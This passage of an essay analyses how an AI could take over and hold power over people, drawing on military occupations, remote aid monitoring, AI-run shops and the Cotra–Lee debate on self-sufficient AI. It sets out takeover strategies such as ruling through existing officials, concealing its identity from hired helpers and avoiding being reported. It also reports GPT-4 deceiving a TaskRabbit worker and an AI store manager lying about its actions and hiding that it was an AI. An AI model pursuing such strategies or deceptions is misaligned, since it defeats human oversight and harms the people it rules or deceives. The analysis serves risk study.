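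Another reader pointed out that the Spanish did not speak the local languages at first. They ruled through local elites and kept the existing systems of tribute and forced labour, and direct control took much longer. In Peru they installed a puppet emperor, Manco Inca, who later rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements. Spain did not fully control the region until 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived.

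Kokotajlo suggested that the modern equivalent might be a war between people with AI advisers and people without them, in which the advisers gradually became the real rulers. Humans would do the fighting in this scenario, but it would require a large group of people with a grievance or an ambition that an AI could serve, as the Aztecs' resentful subjects had.

### When occupation fails and when conquest pays

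In *Occupational Hazards*, Edelstein judged that only seven of 26 military occupations since 1815 had succeeded. According to a Cato Institute summary of the book, these were cases in which an outside power seized territory without claiming sovereignty over it, so they don't include colonies such as Nigeria. In an earlier article about 24 occupations, he found that an occupation generally has to be long to succeed, but that long occupations tend to provoke nationalist resistance. The great successes were West Germany and Japan after the Second World War, where fear of the Soviet Union gave people a reason to accept American troops.

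Edelstein counted seven of 26 occupations as successes because the occupier got what it wanted at an acceptable cost. Some of the failures still controlled territory for years, so the figure doesn't estimate an AI's chance of holding a country. An AI would also have no voters at home calling for withdrawal. But Germans and Japanese could work with the Americans expecting them to hand back power eventually, and an AI that meant to rule permanently could not honestly offer that.

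The political scientist Peter Liberman argued in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) that a ruthless conqueror can profit from a modern industrial society, a more worrying conclusion for people who count on refusal. Such a society produces much worth taking, and its people depend on wages and on food from elsewhere. Its railways, telephones and central offices also help the conqueror control it. Nazi Germany took a large share of western Europe's output this way, with the help of local businesses and officials.

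In 1923, France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main coal region, to collect war reparations. Miners and railway workers refused to cooperate, and the German government paid them to stay idle. For months the occupiers got less coal than Germany had been delivering before the occupation. Then the German government ran out of money and called off the resistance, and deliveries recovered.

Strikers in the Ruhr could hold out as long as someone outside the occupiers' control fed them. An AI that controlled banks and food distribution could cut off such support much faster than the French did. But the AI would also have to survive the strike, and it might depend on the strikers for electricity from hour to hour, whereas France did not depend on the Ruhr's miners in that way.

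Germany's exploitation of western Europe is also an imperfect guide to whether an occupier can keep an advanced economy running. Germany needed weapons, food and labour for a war that lasted under six years, and could tolerate run-down machinery in the countries it occupied. An AI waiting for robots to replace its workers might need chip factories and power grids to run well for longer.

The occupation of Iraq went badly in part because the United States broke up institutions it could have used. It had governed occupied Japan through the emperor and the existing ministries. Looters stripped many of Baghdad's ministries soon after American troops arrived, and in May 2003 the occupation authority barred senior members of Saddam Hussein's Baath party from public jobs and dissolved the army. These orders removed many experienced administrators and left several hundred thousand men with military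 training out of work. Some joined the insurgency, and the United States spent years fighting it while building a new army and police force.

The two orders were one of several causes. The Americans also had too few troops for what they were trying to do, Sunni and Shia groups fought for power, and foreign fighters came in. Even so, the contrast with Japan suggests that an AI would be foolish to get rid of a country's officials before it could do their work itself.

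### Did self-government make France easier to hold?

Comparisons between countries such as Iraq and Japan are weak evidence because so much else differs between them. Ferwerda and Miller (2014), in *Political Devolution and Resistance to Foreign Rule*, tried to reduce this problem by comparing places within France. After France's defeat in 1940, Germany occupied the north and west and left the south to a French government based in Vichy. They compared towns and villages close to the dividing line, assuming that the side each fell on was locally arbitrary, and concluded that there was less resistance in places under Vichy. They argued that French groups with a share in power were less likely to fight, while groups that Vichy excluded did much of the fighting.

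Matthew Kocher and Nuno Monteiro objected that the line was not arbitrary. Germany had drawn it to keep important railways on its own side, and blowing up railways was one of the resistance's main activities. There may have been more sabotage on the German side simply because more of the targets were there. Ferwerda and Miller replied that the railways did not account for their result.

Even if its conclusion is right, the study can't show how France would have behaved with no French government at all. French officials handled much of the daily administration in the German zone too, and Germany occupied the south in November 1942, so the study compares more German control with less.

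The French police were essential to the German occupation of France. Historians usually put the number of German police in the occupied zone in mid-1942 at just under 3,000, compared with about 100,000 French police in the country as a whole. The German army was also there, but it was mainly preparing for an Allied landing.

*Nationalism, Collaboration, and Resistance*, a case study of occupied France, argues that nationalism can lead people to resist, acquiesce or collaborate, depending on which other political goals their leaders attach to it. Vichy's leaders were nationalists who worked with Germany, although they could have fought on in 1940.

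A trusted leader can also make collaboration respectable. Marshal Philippe Pétain, who headed the Vichy government, was famous for commanding French troops at Verdun in 1916. The army rotated regiments through that battle, so chance largely determined which ones served under him. *Heroes and Villains* used intelligence files on 95,314 collaborators and found that the home towns of the regiments he had commanded produced 7% more collaborators. The effect is modest, but it suggests that an AI would gain by ruling through someone people already admired.

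### Venezuela in 2026

The United States tried to steer Venezuela without occupying it. In January 2026, American forces captured its president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid on Caracas but left most of his government in place. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president. In an interview, she called the day of his capture a milestone that had begun a transformation (Kurmanaev, 2026, *Para Delcy Rodríguez, el día de la captura de Maduro*).

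Washington's main hold on Venezuela is oil. The Rio Times' *Venezuela Geopolitics Explained 2026* (2026) describes American control of the country's oil sales. The Rio Times' *US Warns Venezuela Opposition on Oil Deals* (2026) reports that a Pentagon office holds 35% of the largest oil venture and that White House officials warned the opposition leader María Corina Machado not to disturb the deals. The United States had long said it wanted democracy in Venezuela, but it was now protecting agreements made with Maduro's former colleagues.

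Venezuela is the closest recent parallel to an AI that removes one leader and controls a country's income from a distance. Venezuelan officials, soldiers and oil workers kept doing their jobs without an occupying army to force them. Rodríguez and her colleagues gained too, because they stayed in office.

It is less clear what the arrangement can achieve beyond oil. In October, *Venezuela Cabinet Shake-Up Reported 19 Oct* (The Rio Times, 2026) relayed an unconfirmed Spanish newspaper report that Washington was considering a new cabinet without Diosdado Cabello, one of the most powerful figures of the Maduro years. By December, a presidential election still had no date (Lopez, *Maduro's Successor Calls Raid a New Start*, 2026). Either Washington did not press hard for these changes or the Venezuelan government managed to delay them. Like the British in Africa, the Americans may be getting cooperation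 by letting their partners keep most of their power.

The raid also made the threat behind the oil controls credible, since Rodríguez had seen her predecessor captured. An AI could perhaps freeze a government's accounts, but it would need someone else's commandos to capture a president. Less than a year of cooperation shows that this kind of rule can start with little force, but not that it can last. In the Netherlands, the largest strikes came after nearly three years of German occupation.

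### Which of these advantages an AI would have

Occupiers needed the fewest resources to rule where they had force in reserve, the country's institutions still worked, local people gained by cooperating, and nobody expected an outside power to drive the occupiers out.

A president who used AI to seize more power would already have the army and the civil service, but an AI acting for itself would have to find people or machines to use force for it. It might threaten to shut down the power grid, but a long blackout would also stop its data centres, and officials who understood this would doubt the threat.

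An AI can keep institutions working more easily if it takes control quietly. In gradual-handover scenarios, ministries and electricity companies carry on as before. A takeover that began with a pandemic would kill or scatter the officials through whom the AI could have ruled with few resources, so the British and German records of ruling through local people don't support such scenarios.

The chance of outside rescue depends on how far the takeover reaches. If an AI seized one country, its neighbours would have strong reasons to intervene, and their promises of help could encourage strikes, as the exiled Dutch government's call did. If it controlled every government, no foreign army could come, but people might still hope to free themselves by disabling nearby data centres.

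An AI could offer its helpers a lot, including money, medical treatment and power over their rivals, but it would have difficulty convincing them that the offer would last. Chiefs in Nigeria could expect the British to keep needing them because there were so few British officials. An AI's helpers would have to consider what would happen once robots could do their jobs. Spain broke its treaties with its native allies after they had helped it win, and people who suspected an AI of planning the same would have the most reason to refuse to help while it still needed them. The AI could avoid this problem as long as its helpers didn't know who they were working for.

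## Whether a distant manager can direct and check people on the spot

An AI that hides what it is may keep human workers from refusing to help, but it still has to find out whether they did what it paid for. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. The principal, here the AI, wants a task done, but the agent, here the worker, may have other aims and usually knows more about how the task went.

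Suppose a manager in another country pays a mechanic $500 to repair a generator and receives a photograph of a clean machine. The mechanic may have repaired it. He may also have wiped it down and done nothing else, photographed a different generator, or fitted a worn part that will fail next month. If an honest repair would cost him $400 in parts and time, he saves $400 by faking it. Let p be the chance that the manager catches a fake, and L the amount the mechanic would then lose, including unpaid fees and future work. A mechanic who cares only about money will do the repair if

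p × L > $400

If the manager catches one fake in ten, the mechanic must stand to lose more than $4,000 when caught, or he gains by faking the work. A regular customer might be able to withhold that much in future work. A stranger who hires him once can only withhold the $500 fee, so would have to catch more than four fakes in five. Many mechanics would do the job honestly anyway, but a manager who can't meet them doesn't know which ones.

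An AI could monitor a generator all day with a meter. The meter would show whether the generator was running, but not whether it would soon break down. The AI could also send someone to inspect it, but the inspector might stay at home, or take $50 from the mechanic to approve the work.

### Aid projects that managers cannot visit

Aid agencies have struggled with this problem for decades, because they pay for work in war zones that their managers can't safely visit. *From face-to-face to face-to-screen* (Donini and Maxwell, 2013) describes remote management, in which an agency withdraws its senior staff and leaves the work to junior local employees, partner organisations or contractors.

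In the 1980s the United States funded aid in the parts of Afghanistan held by rebels fighting the Soviet Union, but forbade its citizens to go there. Afghan and Pakistani staff ran the projects from Pakistan. Many projects existed only on paper, and rebel commanders diverted large amounts of aid to their war.

Even the presence of an American army in Afghanistan after 2001 didn't solve the problem of checking work on the spot. The military paid contractors to fit grates over culverts, the drains under roads, so that insurgents couldn't hide bombs in them. Investigators identified at least 2,500 places that should have had grates. At least hundreds never got them, according to the Anchorage Daily News (2013), and many of the records contained no photographs or other proof of finished work. The Washington Examiner's *US-backed former Afghan government was ‘a white collar criminal enterprise’*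 links one company's substandard grates to the deaths of two American service members.

In Kabul, up to seven of 32 clinics were more than five kilometres from the coordinates that the American aid agency USAID and the Afghan health ministry had supplied (Government Executive, *U.S. Aid Agency Can’t Accurately Locate Health Clinics in Afghanistan, IG Says*, 2016). An AI that used these coordinates to inspect those clinics by satellite would have looked at the wrong buildings.

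In Syria, some suppliers cheated on whatever the aid organisations didn't check. One organisation accepted food parcels by weight, and the supplier filled them with cheaper goods than it charged for, according to *Oversight in Challenging Environments* (2018), a report by USAID's inspector general. A Jordanian subcontractor secretly hired another organisation to do its work for less and kept billing the full price. In another case, a senior manager had a hidden stake in two shops that existed only to cash in food vouchers meant for Syrians (USAID inspector general, *Deputy Chief of Party Debarred for Diversion of Vouchers in Syria*).

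Local staff also falsify reports when they fear someone nearby more than they fear head office. When an armed group linked to al-Qaeda threatened aid workers in north-western Syria, the workers put its fighters on the list of people receiving food and sent USAID false lists to hide it. Code and Dagger's *Under Threat, US-Based NGO Gave Food Kits to al Qaeda-Linked Group* quotes the inspector general's account. Paying the workers more would not have helped much, because the fighters could reach them and USAID could not protect them. Villagers in Kalyvas's account of civil war keep quiet for the same reason.

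The most extensive reports come from Somalia. United Nations investigators found evidence of diverted aid in all 55 of the camps for displaced people they looked at, according to a confidential report that journalists obtained in 2023. People complained of having to hand over up to half of their cash aid to "gatekeepers", the camp managers and others who control who gets help, or risk eviction. U4's *Aid diversion and corruption in Somalia*, a review by an anti-corruption research centre, adds that a new count near the city of Baidoa found 45% fewer households in need than the old register listed, and some of the missing households had probably never existed.

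These findings don't show how much aid is diverted across Somalia. UN bodies were more cautious about the scale than the outside firm that did part of the work, and some camp residents told researchers they considered the payments a reasonable rent. The goods often arrive. A 2014 American audit found that food was reaching the intended people in and around Syria, and the Red Cross fed 1.2 million people at the height of Somalia's 2011 famine.

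An AI with plenty of money might accept losses like these, but they do less damage to aid than they would to most of the work an AI would need to keep its hardware running. If a gatekeeper takes half of a family's cash, the family can still buy food with the rest. But a half-finished repair doesn't restart a power station, and one counterfeit part can stop a machine that thousands of honest workers have kept running.

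### Which checks helped

Donini and Maxwell's best example of success is mine clearance in Afghanistan. Until 2002, managers ran the programme from Islamabad in Pakistan, with only a handful of foreign advisers inside Afghanistan at any time. About half a dozen Afghan organisations did the work, and a separate one assigned the tasks and inspected the results. Villagers wanted the mines gone, no side in the war objected, and everybody could see where the money came from. Donini and Maxwell also credit the foreign advisers, who could go and look for themselves.

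During the Somali famine, some agencies set up call centres that phoned clinics and local partners to ask whether staff had turned up and supplies had arrived. Reports became quicker, clearer and more consistent, but nobody measured how much aid this saved. Agencies also hired outside firms as monitors, with mixed results. U4 cites reports from Puntland, in the north-east, that monitors took bribes to invent their findings, but an independent firm helped uncover the diversion in the 55 camps.

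Checks also fail because nobody carries them out. USAID designed a new monitoring system for Afghanistan to make up for having fewer of its own staff there, but its inspector general found that the agency had used the system on only one of 127 projects. In a 2025 evaluation that U4 cites, 65% of the people in Somalia who had used a complaints service said they never got an answer.

Donini and Maxwell think remote management gets worse with time, because it uses up trust that people built by meeting in person. A senior Afghan aid worker told them that he used to settle village quarrels but could no longer travel to the villages. "My white beard carries no weight," he said. The UN did get reliable reports from remote parts of Afghanistan, including phone videos of incidents that had hurt civilians. But its sources were often people who had dealt with aid workers for years. Such networks were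 much weaker in Somalia and Syria, and a hidden AI would have to start without one.

### Experiments with phone calls, cameras and pay

Aid agencies rarely know what would have happened without a particular check. Economists have tested a few checks in India by introducing them in randomly chosen places and comparing the results with those in other places.

The state government of Telangana set out to pay nearly a billion dollars to 5.7 million farmers, and relied on local officials to deliver the money. In randomly chosen areas, the officials were told that callers would phone farmers to ask how the payments had gone. *Improving Last-Mile Service Delivery Using Phone-Based Monitoring* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) reports that this reduced the number of farmers who didn't get their money by 7.8%. The improvement is modest. If 20% of farmers had been missing out, for example,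 the calls would have reduced that to about 18.4%. But the calls were cheap, costing 3.6 cents for each extra dollar that reached a farmer, according to the World Bank's *India* (2025), which documents the study's data.

The calls worked without anyone visiting a village because farmers knew whether they had received the money and had good reason to complain if they hadn't. The manager with the broken generator could similarly phone the people whose lights depend on it.

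Cameras and pay incentives had a much larger effect on teachers in rural India. *Monitoring Works*, by Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, reports an experiment in 113 schools. In 57 of them, chosen at random, teachers had to prove their attendance each day with dated and timed photographs, and their pay depended on how many days they came. Teachers were absent 21% of the time in these schools and 42% in the others. Pupils' test scores rose by 0.17 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 57th.

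A teacher could have posed for the photographs and then ignored the children. *Monitoring Works*, an early report by Duflo and Hanna (2005), suggests that this didn't happen, since teachers in open schools were as likely to be teaching whether or not they had a camera. The cameras let the employer manage from a distance, but the researchers had to send people to both groups of schools without warning to establish that the cameras could be trusted.

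*Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2011), the final version of the study, used a statistical model of teachers' decisions to separate the effect of the money from the effect of being watched, and found that teachers responded strongly to the money.

A similar scheme for nurses in the Udaipur district of Rajasthan failed. A non-governmental organisation recorded government nurses' attendance at their health centres, and the government began to punish those who were absent most. Attendance improved a great deal at first, but after a few months local health officials let nurses claim more and more "exempt days", on which absence didn't count. *Putting a Band-Aid on a corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2016) found that within 18 months the scheme no longer had any effect. J-PAL's *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India* notes that the number of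 patients did not increase even while the scheme was working.

The problem with the nurses' scheme was enforcement, not the attendance records. The organisation that collected the records didn't control the nurses' pay, and the officials who did had little interest in making them come to work. But the teachers' employer ran the schools itself and applied its own rule. Attendance was also a better measure of a teacher's work than of a nurse's, because the children were already at school, while a nurse who came to work might have no patients to treat.

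An AI that hired and paid its own workers would be in a similar position to the teachers' employer. One that worked through a captured ministry would be closer to the organisation in Udaipur. It could know exactly who was absent and still depend on middle managers to act on it. It might bypass those managers by paying staff directly, as long as the staff and the banks accepted its authority to do so.

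### AI systems that have managed people

In early 2023, researchers from the group that later became METR tested whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, could get help from a person. GPT-4 got a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have poor eyesight. A researcher had to carry out many of the steps for GPT-4, so the test showed little more than that a model could deceive a stranger in a short exchange.

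By 2026, AI systems were managing employees for weeks at a time. Andon Labs, which tests AI by letting it run real businesses, signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave an AI called Luna $100,000 and instructions to make a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed candidates by phone, hired two full-time workers, and chose the stock and prices. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that the staff greet customers and fill the shelves.

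Luna made mistakes in staff schedules and placed large orders the shop didn't need, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. It also monitored its workers by camera, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. A computer-written entry in an incident database, OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), adds that Luna made false statements about what it had done and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan.

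At a café in Stockholm, another of the company's AI managers, Mona, ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When the baristas pointed this out, Mona suggested using a high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account, which says the baristas put Mona's strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reports that by early May the café had sold more than $5,700 of food and drink but had less than $5,000 of its starting budget left. Some of that budget presumably went on opening costs.

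AI models have improved since the spring of 2026, and a newer one would probably ask about the stove. Mona's mistakes are more useful as evidence of how much it relied on the staff's goodwill, as when the baristas told it about the eggs. Workers who resented an AI could do exactly what it ordered without warning it about its mistakes, which could be dangerous in a power station.

People at Andon Labs also did things for the AI that no model could have done alone. Fortune (2026) reports that the company signed the lease, legally employs the shop workers and guarantees their pay. The workers therefore had a human-run company to complain to and some assurance that following Luna's instructions was lawful. Their cooperation is weak evidence of how people would treat an AI with no company behind it.

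Customers can exploit an AI manager too. Anthropic and Andon Labs put an AI in charge of a vending machine in the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal*, where people quickly manipulated it, according to Vending Times' *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026). One reporter used forged minutes of a board meeting, according to the newspaper's own account. The AI had no easy way to check whether the meeting had taken place.

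### Hiring strangers through RentAHuman

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, comes closer to the situation of an AI that needs help from people it has never dealt with. The Decoder thought the site was probably a joke, but it has become a real company. According to heise online's *Rent a human*, AI agents search the site's list of people by skill and place and message them, or advertise a task and a budget. Typical tasks include delivering things, taking photographs and attending events, and workers receive cryptocurrency when they finish.

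The site claimed more than 776,000 sign-ups by July, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent, and the Law Isn’t Ready* (2026). The lawyer who wrote the article had signed up mostly out of curiosity. The founder's profile on Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* lists 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly revenue after two weeks, or four cents per user. That is the site's revenue, not workers' earnings, but it suggests that few users were doing much paid work.

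The first reports of the work were discouraging. One early task offered $40 to collect a parcel from a post office, and thirty people applied but nobody collected it, according to Landes in *Rent-a-Human*. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter describes looking for work for two days and earning nothing. He disliked how many messages an AI employer sent him, some of them to his work email, and his last job, putting up flyers, turned out to be an advertisement for an AI company. Wilkins, in *Boss Moves*, concludes that AI agents are badly suited to managing people.

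That conclusion goes too far for a website that was a few weeks old. The parcel is better evidence that an AI can easily find willing people, since thirty were willing to work for one they knew nothing about. The failure was in getting one of them to the post office, which better models could fix. It is also unclear how much of the site's work AI directs, since people write some of the requests themselves.

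### What constant attention could change

An AI could give every worker the attention that human managers don't have time to give. It could phone all 5.7 million farmers after every payment, speak to each in their own language, and answer every complaint. It could watch all 127 projects in Afghanistan. In Syria, suppliers charged several donors for the same services, and an AI with access to all the donors' accounts might have noticed within minutes. Many of the problems in remote aid arose because nobody had time to look, so in this respect the historical record probably makes an AI's task seem harder than it would be.

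An AI could do even more if workers wore cameras and earpieces, as Lee imagined. It could watch the mechanic fit the part and guide him through the repair, which might also make him more productive.

But a distant manager can't check what no camera or sensor records. An AI reading the invoices for the Syrian food parcels would have seen the right weight, and somebody had to open a box to find the cheap goods. Workers on the spot can also use AI to forge photographs, receipts and perhaps live video, and they choose what to forge. A manager can respond by asking for evidence at unpredictable moments, or by comparing reports from people who don't know one another.

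That comparison is only useful if the people are independent. Suppose one inspector in five would take a bribe. If two inspectors act separately, both will lie in only 4% of cases, but if the same gang can bribe or threaten both, the figure stays near 20%. In the Somali camps, the managers, local officials and aid staff who took a share of the money often worked together. An AI could look for such connections in phone records and bank transfers, though it might miss family and clan ties.

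A distant manager who finds out that someone has cheated or refused also needs a way to do something about it. USAID cut off funding and barred or suspended 36 people and companies over fraud in Syria. In the Afghan culvert case, prosecutors arrested the head of the construction company. An AI in hiding couldn't take a dishonest mechanic to court, and if it threatened him, he might go to the police.

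Checking people also makes discovery more likely, because it involves more people. Al-Shabaab, the armed group that controlled much of southern Somalia, treated people who collected data for aid agencies as possible spies. If each of an AI's helpers had a 1% chance of reporting something odd, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report would be about 39% with 50 helpers and over 99% with 500. A single report might not lead anywhere, because the police get many strange reports.

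Luna's recruitment shows how an AI might try to avoid such reports. According to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, Luna didn't tell some candidates that it was an AI when it judged that this would put them off. An AI that ran an ordinary business might not need to hide. The legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen warned forty years ago that a company could lose all its people without outsiders noticing, because its products and paperwork would look the same, according to JURIST. People hired by a business that an AI ran would have nothing suspicious to report, and the business could sue a mechanic who cheated it. It would have these advantages only while the work it gave people was lawful, so the advantages would help an AI to earn money and maintain machines much more than to use force.

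## How many people AI systems need to keep running

Keeping an AI's computers running takes a chain of industries, from power stations to quartz mines, and most of the people who work in them never see a data centre. Until robots can do this work, an AI would have to pay, persuade or control everyone in the chain whose work it needed, which is a much larger task than hiring one mechanic and checking one repair.

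### From the data centre to the mine

The table gives rough times for a complete stoppage, in which everyone at one link stops work and nobody replaces them. No country has tried this, so the times are estimates based on how long stocks, spares and machines usually last.

| Link | What people do there | When running AI systems would feel a stoppage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity grid | Balance supply and demand, repair lines and substations | Hours to days |
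| Power stations and fuel | Run and repair turbines, keep gas or coal arriving | Hours to weeks |
| Data centres | Replace failed parts, maintain the cooling, guard the site | Days or weeks for the cooling, years for the chips |
| Makers of spare parts | Build transformers, pumps and circuit breakers | Months to years, when something fails and the spares have run out |
| Chip factories | Service the machines and trace defects | Years, as old chips wear out |
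| Suppliers and mines | Make chip-making machines, chemicals and silicon, dig ore and quartz | Years, after the factories have used up their stocks |

Electricity is the most urgent need because grids store very little of it, so supply has to match demand from second to second. In February 2021 a winter storm knocked out so many power stations in Texas that the grid came within about five minutes of total collapse, according to its operator. Controllers saved it by ordering blackouts. An AI could do the controllers' job of reading screens and giving orders, but it couldn't thaw the frozen equipment at the gas wells.

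Data centres can't get by on their own for long. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, was the largest AI data centre in early December 2026, with 1,246 megawatts for its computers, according to TMTPost's *马斯克：Colossus 2数据中心IT电力容量将在约30天内翻倍*. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) says that the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Jin (2026), in *Colossus 2 набирает мощность*, reports that the site will get batteries holding 3.3 gigawatt-hours. Allowing 40% extra for cooling and other equipment, as Epoch AI does for many sites, fully charged batteries would last

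3,300 MWh ÷ (1,246 MW × 1.4) ≈ 1.9 hours

Elon Musk expects the site's capacity to double within about a month, which would halve that time.

Many data centre developers now plan to generate their own electricity. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of gas power planned specifically for data centres. A site with its own turbines could keep running if the grid collapsed, but it would still need people to maintain the turbines and keep gas flowing through the pipelines. Output from shale gas wells also falls steeply in their first year, so people would have to keep drilling new ones.

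Data centres employ few people. JLARC, the Virginia legislature's audit commission, reported in 2024 that a typical 250,000-square-foot building has about 50 full-time workers, half of them contractors. If they shared round-the-clock shifts equally, about 12 would be there at any moment. Fortune (2026) cites a US Chamber of Commerce figure of under 200 local jobs for a typical data centre. *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs* (Pitcock, 2026), a blog post by an Oracle executive, gives a figure of more than a thousand per site. Oracle has a reason to give a high figure, because it wants communities to welcome its data centres, but the largest AI sites are also far bigger than a typical building in Virginia. Even at Oracle's figure, a hundred sites would employ only about 100,000 people.

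Chips fail often, but a data centre could lose many of them before it stopped. Meta reported in 2024 that unexpected faults had interrupted training 419 times in 54 days on a cluster of 16,384 chips. Software handled most of the interruptions, and only three needed significant work by engineers. Faulty processors and their memory caused roughly 200 of the interruptions. If each of those 200 faults had permanently disabled a chip that nobody replaced, the cluster would have lost 8–9% of its chips in a year and half of them in seven or eight years. This is a rough estimate, because some of the faults were probably temporary, while chips fail more often as they age.

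Other spare parts could run out sooner. A US government advisory council reported in 2024 that large power transformers took 80 to 210 weeks to arrive. If one failed and there was no spare, the site it supplied might lose power for years, even if all its chips still worked.

Most leading AI chips come from the Taiwanese company TSMC, which has more than 80,000 employees. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. ASML has about 5,000 suppliers. Chip factories also need reliable electricity. When a 2021 storm cut the power to Samsung's factory in Austin, the factory took more than a month to get back to normal.

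Stockpiles can delay the effects of a stoppage early in the supply chain. Much of the world's purest quartz, which goes into the crucibles where manufacturers melt silicon for chips, comes from around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. A hurricane shut the mines there in September 2024, but they reopened within weeks and no chip shortage followed. A permanent closure would have been much more serious.

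### Self-sufficient AI

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines an AI population as self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after "every human being suddenly dropped dead". The definition covers the AI systems along with their chips, power stations, factories and robots.

According to Cotra, AI systems would have to use robots to repair their power supply and buildings to avoid shutting down. They could make more copies of themselves for a while by improving their software, but would eventually have to mine materials, make chips and build power stations. To keep growing, they would need new technology whenever a resource ran short.

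An AI capable of all this would still not be self-sufficient if people had never given it robots to do the work. Cotra thinks companies in the AI supply chain would deploy such systems within a couple of years of their becoming capable, because the companies want to automate and few regulations stop them. That timeline is more plausible for chip designers than for mining companies or electricity networks, which replace equipment over decades.

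In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three thresholds on the way to full automation. An industry reaches *adequacy* when machines can produce something, however little, without any people. It reaches *parity* when removing the AI would reduce output more than removing the people. It reaches *supremacy* when removing the people would increase output. Farming hasn't reached adequacy, because tractors increase the harvest but can't grow anything without people. Chess is past supremacy, because a human partner can only make a good chess program play worse.

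The invented figures below show how a copper mine that produces 100 tonnes a day with people and AI together might pass these thresholds.

| Threshold reached | Output without people | Output without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 tonnes | 30 tonnes |
| Adequacy | 5 tonnes | 30 tonnes |
| Parity | 60 tonnes | 20 tonnes |
| Supremacy | 104 tonnes | 10 tonnes |

A chain of industries is harder to automate than a single mine. If every industry in the chain reached parity except the one that made bearings for cooling pumps, and that one produced nothing without people, the data centres would eventually overheat. Even if every industry reached adequacy, that might not be enough. If 8% of all chips failed each year and the automated factories could make only enough to replace 5% of the total, the AI population would slowly shrink.

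Cotra applies the thresholds separately to AI research and to AI production, which includes everything from power stations to chip factories. She thought research was already very close to adequacy and might reach supremacy about three years after that. She expects the resulting AI to learn physical skills from very little data, so she thinks automating production would mainly require building and deploying enough robots. Lee disagrees with her about how long that would take.

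### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years and might arrive within five. In their debate in Asterisk, Lee gave it less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, and he put the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20%.

Lee's forecast draws on his years of reporting on robots. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where Starship's small wheeled robots were delivering lunches. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere, and he suspects that repairs, human help and thin profits held them back. He thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a humanoid robot with all of a person's abilities to hundreds of millions of cheap, durable ones. Cotra thinks robots' main weakness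 is their software, which could improve much faster than their bodies.

A lunch robot has to compete with a cheap human courier, whereas AI companies would pay a great deal for more chips and electricity. The example is therefore better evidence about ordinary services and the less profitable parts of the AI supply chain, such as making pump bearings, than about the most profitable parts. The AI would need the less profitable parts just as much.

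They also disagreed about how many people a mostly automated chain would need. Cotra asked whether a thousand unskilled people with cameras and earpieces could keep an AI population going, alongside millions of robots. Lee thought it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions, because the work is spread across many places. If a mine in Chile needs a person for the 1% of the work that its robots can't do, that person has to be in Chile. Other people have to climb telephone poles or crawl under buildings to connect cables. He added that if an AI needed only a thousand bodies, it could use robots that broke down every week and keep replacing them.

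Cotra guessed that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to keep running, and Lee agreed. If the number is 20 million, automating 99% of the work would still leave 200,000 people, and getting down to 1,000 would require automating 99.995%. Lee expects machines to do 95 to 99% of many jobs and people to do the rest, so an AI could still depend on a large workforce even after almost all the work was automated.

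### Knowledge that isn't in the textbooks

Lee asked what would happen if everyone in the chip industry disappeared, leaving only the machines and the textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because much of what the workers know has never been written down. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings stop one particular machine from going wrong.

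Cotra replied that companies will probably have trained AI on this knowledge before any takeover, because automating the work would be profitable. Cotra also said that AI might become so good at learning that it could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Lee questioned how profitable automation would be, since a factory would save wages but might not make chips any faster. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that American chip factories struggle to find trained workers. Cotra added that AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make. Both points suggest that companies would pay to automate this work. Collier also noted that this incentive is weaker further up the supply chain. For that part of the chain, Cotra's argument relies on general-purpose robots that can learn unfamiliar tasks.

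TSMC's first factory in Arizona gives some support to each side. In 2023 the company postponed the start of production from 2024 to 2025, saying it had too few skilled workers to install the equipment. It brought in technicians from Taiwan, and the factory now makes advanced chips in large numbers. Tacit knowledge caused a delay, but TSMC was able to move it to another continent within a few years because the people who had it were there to help. In Lee's thought experiment, those people are gone, so it is a stronger objection to a sudden takeover than to gradual automation.

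Learning by trial and error would also take time. An advanced chip takes about three months to make, although engineers can test single steps much faster. If the power stayed on and half of an AI's chips lasted seven or eight years, the AI could keep running through a few years of failed attempts to make new ones, but not through the decades Lee has in mind.

### Extinction, control and a thousand helpers

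An AI would have to be self-sufficient to outlive humanity, but Cotra thinks it could control the world before reaching that point by getting people to do the physical work it still needed. It could also use that control to make people build the machines that would eventually replace them.

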